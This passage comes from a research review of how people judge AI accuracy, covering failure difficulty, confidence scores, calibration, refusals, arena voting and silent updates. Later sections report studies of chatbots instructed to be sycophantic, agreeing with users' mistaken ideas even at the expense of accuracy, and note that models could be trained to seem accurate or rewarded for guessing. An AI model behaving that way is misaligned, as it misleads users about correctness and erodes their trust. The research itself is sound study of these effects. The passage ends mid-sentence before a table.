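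The average bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, which is not a significant difference. The true difference could plausibly be as large as roughly 3 cents, about the effect of two extra failures. The experiment therefore rules out a large penalty for failing on simple diagrams, but not a modest one.

Anthis and colleagues had expected a penalty, partly because of the findings by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss. Bids did not follow the same pattern as estimates, perhaps partly because participants could compare each diagram with a sketch of what it should look like, so easy failures were no more noticeable than hard ones. In the experiment with laptops and jackets, by contrast, difficulty mattered largely because people overlooked mistakes on the harder sentences.

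Before bidding, participants also saw a summary of the results, including the share of failures, so they did not need to estimate the tool's overall accuracy from memory. An easy failure might have counted for more if they had. Similarly, once Lu and Yin told people a model's accuracy, the model's agreement with those people still affected their opinion of it but no longer affected how much they relied on it.

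Anthis and colleagues also asked people before and after the experiment how useful they expected AI to be, for example whether it made them more productive. The change in their answers differed significantly between easy and hard failures. But the difference was small and the questions were about AI in general, so this is weak evidence that people thought the tool itself was less accurate.

Bids also measure less than an estimate of overall accuracy does, because each bid was for one diagram, and the diagrams ranged from simple to complex. Someone who had learned that the tool failed at simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for the complex ones, leaving their average bid about the same. The pattern was easy to learn because the ten attempts ran from simplest to most complex or the reverse.

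Anthis and colleagues propose that people may accept strange failures if they can predict them, much as they accept that a calculator can't hold a conversation. They suggest testing this with failures that follow a less obvious pattern.

People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did seem to penalise easy failures. After five failures, they bid significantly less if the failures had been on simple diagrams. This fits Raux and Dreyfuss's account if people who know little about AI fall back on what they know about humans. However, the result was exploratory, and the researchers had compared many subgroups.

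The wrong answer a model gives can also make its mistake seem more or less human. For *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed ten students and five engineers with a background in machine learning, after they had reviewed the outputs of three image classifiers. Several said mistaking a cat for a dog was less serious than mistaking it for an airplane. Even people with technical training considered more than the number of errors, though the interviews don't show whether the kind of mistake changes people's estimates of accuracy.

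Heuer and Breiter suggest that developers could signal accuracy by designing systems whose mistakes look plausible. But a model that only learned to make its mistakes more plausible would seem better without being right more often. Papenmeier and colleagues raise the same concern about training models to seem accurate, because users could then rely on them too much.

### Severe mistakes and late mistakes

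Some mistakes matter more because of their consequences. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting teenagers on social media. Each person reviewed an AI's labels for 14 images and learned the right answer after each one.

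The AI made at most one mistake, always a false alarm, so its observed accuracy was either 93% or 100%. The mistake came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had rated possible mistakes as severe or not. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire.

| When the mistake came | Trust, severe mistake | Trust, minor mistake |
|---|---|---|
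| First | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random point | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No mistake | 3.40 | 3.26 |

Minor mistakes made almost no difference to trust, while severe ones lowered it, especially when they came last. The two groups in the bottom row saw no mistakes, but their ratings still differed by 0.14, so small differences may not be reliable. The gap of 0.68 between no mistake and a severe one at the end is much larger than that, but the gap of 0.26 between severe mistakes at the start and at the end is less convincing.

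When Freel and colleagues compared individual groups, they found significant differences only in the military setting, where groups with a severe mistake at the end differed from those with a minor mistake or none. With 16 groups of about 23 people each, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

People may have trusted the AI less without thinking it was less accurate. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." That person had counted correctly and had a good reason to trust the AI less, because the expected harm from a model depends on both how often it is wrong and how much damage each mistake does. Two models with 93% accuracy can therefore deserve different levels of trust.

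The effect of timing is harder to justify, because the AI's accuracy is the same whenever the mistake comes. Freel and colleagues think people gave recent events too much weight, and a late mistake left no time for their trust to recover. One participant who saw a mistake on the first image thought the AI was bad but changed their mind as it got the others right. The entomologists who judged insect labels, by contrast, gave too much weight to the early labels, perhaps because a long run of wrong labels is harder to forgive than a single mistake.

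People may disagree with researchers about which mistakes are severe. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people described how they would react to different chatbot mistakes. They called a biased answer a minor error in 40% of reactions, compared with 18% for a factual mistake. Their reactions to made-up information were more about how far to trust the chatbot in future.

### Having to correct the mistakes

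Kocielnik and colleagues' idea that mistakes count more when they cause more work is easier to test if everyone sees the same mistakes. Honeycutt and colleagues came close to this in their 2020 face-detection experiment. All 153 participants marked each image as right or wrong, but some also had to correct the mistakes by deleting boxes that did not contain a face and drawing boxes around faces the model had missed.

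People who corrected the model's mistakes gave significantly lower estimates of its accuracy and trusted it less than those who didn't, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the three rounds. They are unlikely to have differed because one group noticed more mistakes, since both groups had judged every image and nearly everyone had judged them well.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the mistakes better after spending extra time on them. Correct outputs needed no further action, so people moved on from them quickly. People may also have resented the extra work, which would fit Kocielnik and colleagues' explanation.

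However, the people who made corrections also believed that the model was learning from them. They may have held it to a higher standard or felt that it was ignoring their help. To separate these explanations, Honeycutt and colleagues ran the first of their 2026 experiments with a model that was always 80% accurate. Some participants corrected mistakes and others only marked them, and within each group only some believed that the model was learning from their answers.

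Believing that the model was learning made no significant difference. Correcting mistakes also had a weaker effect than before. The paper's abstract says that corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but in this experiment neither effect was significant, though the effect on perceived accuracy was close. People who made corrections did think that the model had changed more for the worse. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so even this finding is not independent confirmation.

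The other two experiments in the 2026 paper used text. A classifier decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks, and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. It was again right 80% of the time in every round. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected wrong labels and rated the highlighted words, and some also replaced those words with ones they thought more relevant. The feedback people gave had no significant effect on their trust or accuracy estimates among either the 144 crowd workers or the 94 students.

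Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the feedback was. A face is either in the picture or not, so drawing a box corrects a clear mistake. Choosing the words that best identify a history book is partly a matter of opinion, so people may feel more like they are teaching the model to think as they do.

Another possible explanation is how much work the mistakes caused. In the face experiment, only mistakes needed extra effort. In the text experiments, people could change the highlighted words whether the label was right or wrong, so extra effort would not have made mistakes stand out. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they never varied subjectivity within the same task.

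Participants' estimates of accuracy also fell between the first and third rounds of the 2026 face experiment, but rose over time in both text experiments. The order of the passages did not cause the rise, because the students saw them in different orders and still thought the classifier was improving. The rise also occurred among people who gave no feedback, so it did not depend on giving feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants came to accept the classifier's reasoning as they saw more of its highlighted words.

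## Confidence, wording and refusals as signs of accuracy

A model's output often includes signs that a user might take as evidence of accuracy, such as a confidence score, a cautious tone, a long explanation or a refusal to answer some questions. A sign is informative only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, or the reverse, but people also respond to signs that are equally common with both.

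### Confidence scores

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 people the same speed-dating task that Yin and colleagues had used, but added a confidence score to each of the model's 40 predictions. The instructions described the score as the model's estimate of the chance that the prediction was correct. After each final answer, participants rated from 0 to 1 how likely the model's prediction was to be right.

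The researchers varied three things. The confidence scores were all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. The observed accuracy over the first 20 cases was 55% or 95%, and participants learned this figure from a summary after those cases. Everyone then saw the same predictions for the last 20 cases, with these results:

| Effect of the higher level, in standard deviations | Belief that predictions were correct | Switching to the model's answer | Trust rating |
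|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not clearly above zero) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence scores thus affected people's beliefs about the predictions more than their use of them. Before the summary, high scores raised average belief by 7.2 percentage points among people whose model had an observed accuracy of 55%. The high- and low-score groups saw identical predictions, so this difference had no basis in accuracy. The midpoints of the two score ranges were 25 points apart, however, so people discounted the scores heavily.

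Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that people used the score as a starting point for their own rating, because both were numbers from 0 to 1. They also suggest that people switch to a model's answer only once their belief in it passes some threshold. That would make sense here, because only 54% of participants' own first answers in the first 20 cases were right, so even a model they rated poorly was worth following.

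A confidence score is most useful if it helps users decide which of a model's predictions to doubt. The experiment did not test this, because each participant saw only high scores or only low ones. The scores would also have been of limited help, because only one of the four models had a confidence score that clearly correlated with correctness over the 40 cases.

Even a good confidence score does not reveal every error. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell correct outputs from incorrect ones with the same score.

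### How well people judge a language model's answers

Chatbots rarely show a confidence score, so users have to judge accuracy from the text alone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can do this. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

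Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test whose questions range from high-school physics to professional exams. The third, a small version of GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a few words. Few participants had the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves.

The researchers also measured each model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the letter of its answer. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

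They compared people's confidence with the models' using expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

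Suppose someone rates 100 answers:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Medium | 30 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| High | 50 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 17 points, or 0.17. The person's average confidence is 64% and the observed accuracy is 51%, so the estimation error is 13 points. The ECE is higher because overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in another.

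A person can have a low ECE without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a model is right 55% of the time, someone who rates every answer at 55% has an ECE of zero. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

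| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Users, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Users, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Users, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
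| Users, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The calibration gap, which is the difference between the first two rows, was 0.160 for GPT-3.5, 0.137 for PaLM 2 and only 0.024 for GPT-4o. With the first two models, people mostly erred by being too confident. The gap in AUC was large for all three. Given one right answer and one wrong one, people would rate the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time, while the model's own confidence would be higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information that the ordinary explanations mostly did not convey.

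The choice of questions may have exaggerated people's overconfidence. To get a wide range of model confidence, the researchers included more uncertain answers than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions but 85% of the larger set. Someone whose estimates were accurate for ordinary trivia would have been overconfident on the selected questions. The selection doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends on how people rank answers, not on how high their ratings are.

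People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's answers in it. For GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, which is not a reliable difference. But people rated their own knowledge, so real experts might have done better.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine kinds of response. Each began by describing the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

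Participants were much more confident in answers with surer wording. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the researchers had varied length independently of correctness. Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

Wording can help people judge accuracy if developers match it to the model's confidence. The researchers estimated this effect by keeping only the ratings of responses whose wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept a "not sure" response if the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" if it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" if it was higher. As the table shows, matched wording lowered people's ECE and raised their AUC for all three models. With GPT-4o, people's ECE was lower than the model's.

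This was a simulation, because no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings, which makes the method look better. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's ECE was 0.203 and their AUC 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations to sound either more or less sure, gave similar results.

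Asking a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its answer. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and it correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When they asked for a short explanation of why it was not sure, it added that a different option was correct. Some of the apparent effect of wording may therefore come from changes in content.

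Matched wording helped people recognise doubtful answers but did not help them find better ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look up the correct one or ask an expert.

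### Confidence in newer models

All three models are now old, and later studies have mostly tested parts of this result on newer models instead of repeating the experiment. Some test whether a model's confidence still tracks its accuracy, because wording that matches the model's confidence can help users only if it does. Many recent tests ask the model to state its confidence, which may give different results from the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used.

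Moore (2026) found in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, that newer models are still overconfident on average. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that answers with higher stated confidence were still generally more likely to be right. But all eight models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a hard test that includes images. The best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, had an average confidence 10.1 points above its accuracy, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. A user of such a model could take an answer given with 90% confidence as more likely to be right than one given with 70% confidence, but not as 90% likely to be right.

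On some tasks, a model's stated confidence does not indicate whether its answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise found little difference between models' confidence in right and wrong answers. It also found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's.

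Users also cannot assume that newer or more accurate models state their confidence more reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The study of authors' ages found that average confidence also differs greatly between models, so one model may sound surer than another without being right more often.

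### Reasoning, highlighting and sources

Recent studies agree that the length of an answer is not a reliable sign of its accuracy, but disagree about how length affects users. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) estimates that people rejected 54% of wrong answers when the answers were of medium length, 25% when they were short and 31% when they were long. A medium answer may contain enough detail to reveal a mistake, but not so much that readers miss it. Steyvers and colleagues instead found that confidence rose steadily with length, but people can feel surer of an answer and still notice a specific error in it.

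Showing people a model's reasoning, whether brief or extensive, can make them agree with it more. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people's final decisions agreed with the AI in 88.7% of cases without its reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. In a second phase, participants had a crucial piece of information that they knew the AI lacked. Reasoning still raised agreement, from 77.3% to 81.3% or 81.7%, depending on its length. Both increases are small, but the second is harder to justify because the reasoning could not have taken the missing information into account.

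People may also pay little attention to whether the reasoning is sound. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that trust depended most on whether people agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. Lu and Yin found a similar habit in their study of speed dates.

Some designs mark the uncertain parts of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, apparently without helping them detect errors. Marking it on whole answers instead lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking it at an intermediate level led people to click fewer links and search the web less, so a display meant to encourage checking can end up replacing it.

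Sources are different because they give users something to check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. But people have to read the sources to get this benefit, because the presence of a citation is weaker evidence than its content. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly.

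### Refusals

A model that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong will be more accurate on the questions it does answer. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right. If it refuses 20 questions at random, it should get about 56 of the other 80 right, which is still 70%. If it would have got only 5 of the 20 refused questions right, it gets 65 of the other 80 right, or 81%. A user who sees only the refusals can't tell which kind of model they have.

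In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals make people think a system's other answers are more accurate. They showed 599 people 18 questions each, mostly about common beliefs, such as whether cracking your knuckles is harmful. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a genuine and an invented answer to every question, and each participant saw as many genuine answers as invented ones. The system never refused in one condition, refused twice in two others and refused four times in the last two. In one of the two-refusal conditions and one of the four-refusal conditions, it explained its refusals by saying it had found too little or conflicting information.

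| Condition | Rated accuracy of genuine answers (1–5) | Rated accuracy of invented answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, unexplained | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, explained | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four refusals, unexplained | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four refusals, explained | 3.91 | 3.16 |

People rated genuine answers as more accurate in all five conditions, but invented answers also averaged slightly above the middle of the scale. Refusals did not significantly change the ratings of either kind of answer. A shift of 0.1 or 0.2 points could have gone undetected, but it would be small compared with the gap of about 0.8 points between genuine and invented answers.

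Nahar and colleagues conclude that people did not take refusals as a sign that the system was selective about what it answered. People were right not to in this experiment, because the researchers had rotated the refusals across questions and half of the remaining answers were genuine in every condition. A system that refused was therefore no more accurate when it answered. These uninformative refusals did not mislead people, but the experiment did not test whether people would notice that a system was more accurate because it refused the right questions, especially over more than 18 questions.

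Real refusals may fall between these extremes. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of invented answers on the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions it could have answered. A model that refuses often can therefore be accurate when it does answer, but much less useful.

Participants also estimated how confident the AI was in each response. They thought it was about 46 percentage points less confident when it refused than when it answered, so they read a refusal as doubt about that question. Among its answers, they thought it was 9.5 points more confident in the genuine ones. Perhaps the wording differed slightly, or people who doubted an answer assumed the AI did too.

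Satisfaction was a poor guide to perceived accuracy. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with invented answers, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the genuine ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on people's preferences could therefore reward them for guessing.

### Withheld advice and belief in one's own expertise

Refusals can change how people use a system even if they don't change how accurate it seems. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Participants chose an option, saw advice from an AI and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

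For some participants, the AI withheld advice on two of the eight decisions. The researchers told these participants that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, but chose the two decisions at random. The other participants got advice every time. The AI always recommended a good option, so its advice was equally accurate in both groups. The researchers compared how often people accepted its advice on the last two decisions, which were the same for both groups.

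| Participants' view of their own financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| High (top 30% or so) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Lower | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

Withholding advice had a significantly more positive effect on people who considered themselves expert than on the rest. The effect on the rest was negative, but not significant by itself. When Wolczynski and colleagues used the accuracy of people's first choices instead of their self-rated expertise, they found no such difference between more and less accurate people. They conclude that people's belief in their competence matters here, rather than their actual competence. However, eight decisions give only a rough measure of a person's accuracy, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of accuracy.

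The self-described experts don't seem to have accepted more advice because they thought it was more accurate. Withholding advice did not significantly raise their confidence in the AI's recommendations compared with its effect on other participants. It mostly prevented a decline in how often they accepted the advice. Among self-described experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, when it sometimes did not.

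Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own opinion. Self-described experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

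## Telling a better model from a worse one

People can pick the better of two models even if they misjudge how accurate each one is. In the glass-factory experiments, participants ranked quality monitors in the right order, but they saw the right answer after every trial. Comparing models is harder without those answers, especially if people aren't told that the model has changed.

### A face-recognition model that changed without notice

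In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice such a change, using two face-recognition models that Microsoft released in 2017 and 2021. The task came from Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in photographs from the American Civil War. A user submits a portrait, the model lists similar faces from the site's collection, and the user decides whether any shows the same person.

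The researchers first measured both models on 20 portraits:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of correct matches found) | 54% | 76% |
| Average precision (1 if all correct matches come first) | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Average number of faces listed | 378 | 20 |

By average precision, the new model did better on 11 portraits and equally well on the other nine.

In an online experiment, 252 people did eight searches each. For each search, the computer chose one of the two models at random without telling participants which. After every search, participants rated the model's accuracy from −100 to 100, and from the second search on, they also judged whether the model had changed since the previous search. To help them, the screen showed the number of results, the waiting time and their own accuracy rating for the current and previous searches.

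Participants were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about what they would have achieved by guessing. They tended to answer "different" whether or not the model had changed, perhaps because most searches used a new portrait and so produced new faces. They gave that answer 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't. This tendency explains why they recognised a change more often than they recognised that the model had stayed the same (57% against 38%), which Mohanty and colleagues interpret as people being better at identifying changes than at noticing when nothing had changed.

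Yet the same people gave the new model an average rating of 33.6 and the old one 18.3, a highly statistically significant difference. The two results are compatible because each average covers about 1,000 searches and the ratings varied widely. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 56 points, so a random search with the new model would be rated higher than a random search with the old one only about 58% of the time.

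Participants also had a much better clue on the screen, the number of faces in each list. In the researchers' own test, attributing lists of more than 35 faces to the old model and the rest to the new one would have been right for 34 of the 40 lists. Someone who applied this rule to each pair of searches would have been right about three-quarters of the time about whether the model had changed. But the cut-off was chosen in hindsight, and participants had no way to know that the length of the list depended more on the model than on the portrait. Neither the number of results nor the waiting time, which the researchers had deliberately varied, was significantly related to how well people told the models apart. Mohanty and colleagues report that people relied on their own accuracy ratings instead, though the paper describes the effect as positive in one place and negative in another.

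The ratings depended heavily on whether people thought they had found a match. This is a reasonable sign of accuracy, but it can mislead, because people still accepted about a quarter of the wrong faces when the list contained no correct match. A model that listed more convincing wrong faces could therefore also have received a higher rating.

People were only slightly better at picking out the correct faces from the new model's lists. They found 63% of the correct matches in those lists, compared with 56% in the old model's, and about 81% of the matches they declared were right with either model. But these figures leave out the new model's main advantage, that its lists contained matches the old model had missed.

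### Users who could switch between the models

When the website added the new model in April 2023, it kept the old one and let users switch between them. Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users to keep a diary for two weeks while they used both models to investigate ten photographs each. The users knew which model was new but not how it differed.

Seven of the ten users generally favoured the new model. Users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19.

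The most obvious difference was again the number of results. For one portrait, the old model listed 598 faces and the new one 28. Some users were glad to have fewer faces to look through, while others enjoyed searching a long list for an unexpected find. Neither preference is strong evidence about accuracy. But users also compared how similar the faces were and how high a known match ranked in each list, which are better evidence. One user saw the old model rank a match second when the new model had missed it altogether.

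Users were less reliable about how the models worked. Two thought the old model was slower, though the two models took the same time. One came to believe the new model could read words on the photographs. Users also disagreed about which model gave more weight to facial features. One called the old model "quite a bit more accurate", though the researchers had measured the new one as more accurate.

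The 27 choices of the old model weren't necessarily mistakes. The researchers didn't measure the models on the photographs that users chose, and the two had tied on nearly half of the test portraits. Calling one model "new" may also have made it more appealing. The diary study suggests that seeing both models' results for the same photograph makes comparison easier, but it therefore can't show whether these users would have noticed the change by themselves.

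### Blind votes on language models

Websites known as arenas offer this kind of comparison for language models, without the labels. A user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for one, and then learns which models wrote them. Users vote for the answer they prefer, so they may choose one they notice is less accurate because it is clearer or friendlier.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much accuracy matters in these votes. They analysed about 128,000 English-language votes from the site Arena, cast in 2024 and 2025, and had another language model score every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. The estimates below are for an average user who votes for one of two answers that are otherwise alike:

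| Difference between the two answers | Votes for the first answer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy score of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| First answer longer by one standard deviation | 60% |

People usually voted against seriously inaccurate answers, but smaller differences in accuracy affected their votes no more than differences in length did. People may be more sensitive to accuracy than this suggests, because some of the accuracy scores are probably wrong. When a second language model rescored a sample of answers as low, medium or high in accuracy, its ratings matched the first model's in only about 81% of cases.

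Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. For this estimate they assume that nobody prefers less accurate answers, but the data fit equally well if 10% of users mildly prefer them. They also treat every vote as separate, so they can't distinguish people who never care about accuracy from people who care about it only on some questions.

Even a user who judges both answers perfectly learns little about which model is better from one vote. Differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the rest came from differences between answers from the same model. A better model will therefore often give the worse of two answers.

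Thousands of votes together are much more informative. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, ranked 116 models using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena. Each model was in more than 2,000 votes on average. They compared this ranking with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72 with a broad index of capabilities and 0.75 with GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. With five other tests, each covering only 10 to 17 of the models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.70.

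More capable models may also present their answers better, so voters could have produced this ranking without checking facts. Style was clearly associated with winning. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 52.6% of the time, after adjusting for length, vocabulary and other features. One with a more varied vocabulary would win about 53.9% of the time.

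Adjusting the ranking for formatting left its correlation with the capability index about the same, at 0.70, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. The full adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places. If style only misled voters, the adjustments should have raised the correlation. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that the votes can't be used to tell whether style is a bias or part of what makes an answer good. To find out, an experiment would have to change the style of an answer without changing its content.

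### Votes on specialist work

Accuracy should influence votes less when users can't check it. *DSArena*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), describes an arena for data analysis, where 779 users submitted their own data and cast 2,038 votes between pairs of complete reports. When users gave reasons for a vote, they cited completeness 61% of the time and accuracy 49% of the time.

The researchers also had three language models judge 500 of these pairs. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better charts. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of those 37 pairs (40.5%), while the three judges chose it in 68–78%.

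With so few pairs, the users could have been choosing at random, so their figure doesn't show that they preferred good charts to correct results. The comparison with the judges is also somewhat circular, because the judges decided which report was more correct. They could have been wrong, and the users knew better what they needed from their own data. Still, users who could reliably recognise the more correct report and cared most about correctness would have chosen it more often than these users did.

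People do better when they have the relevant facts in front of them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared two answers to the same question with the background material beside them. They called the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, their preference matched an automatic correctness score 41 times (72%). The study had no group without the background material, so it doesn't show how much the material helped.

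Knowledge of the subject can serve the same purpose. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations in which users had chosen between responses. Only 12 of the responses made factual claims, and nine of those 12 contained errors. Two users picked the response with the most errors, but an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up.

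Experts may still vote partly on style. Clinicians in *MedArena* (2026), an arena restricted to licensed medical experts, often gave depth, detail and clarity as reasons for their choices, and formatting also significantly influenced them. The paper warns that clinicians could favour persuasive but incorrect answers.

### When a chatbot gets worse

Arena users know that they are comparing two models, but users of a chatbot may not know that anything has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as any change in a system's behaviour that its provider doesn't publicly link to a named version and a date. The change can come from a safety filter or from the rules for choosing which model answers, even if the model itself stays the same.

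For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5 every day and also asked how recent its knowledge was. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it scored proposed reforms lower. The researchers suspect a different model or configuration was running under the same name, and say users could have noticed only by asking the model about itself.

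People's reactions to an announced model don't show that they would have noticed the change unprompted. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found that Reddit users saw releases as changes in capability, reliability and trust, among other things, but these users already knew that a new model had arrived.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that comes closer to testing this. Twenty-four students with basic knowledge of machine learning tried to fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on the same language model, but the researchers instructed one to be sycophantic, which here meant agreeing with users' mistaken ideas. Nobody told the students that the chatbots differed.

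The students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the ordinary chatbot. Their average with the sycophantic one was 5%, which was not significantly different from zero. Yet their ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. In interviews, only seven students described a difference related to sycophancy. Twelve said they had noticed no difference, and five mentioned something else, such as formatting.

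The students did notice some of the consequences. They rated the ordinary chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and thought their program had improved more with it. But several blamed themselves for the difference, including one who believed the sycophantic chatbot had done worse because of uninformed questions. Anyone judging a conversational assistant faces this problem, because its answers depend partly on what the user asks. The students also used each chatbot for only 10–15 minutes and on a different program, which made a fair comparison difficult. With 24 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in ratings.

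### Accuracy and approval

People may even prefer the less accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini different personalities. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. A mildly sycophantic version was told to be supportive and criticise gently, and a strongly sycophantic one was told to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The ordinary version had no such instructions.

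The researchers tested all four on neutral exam questions, and then on questions where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer:

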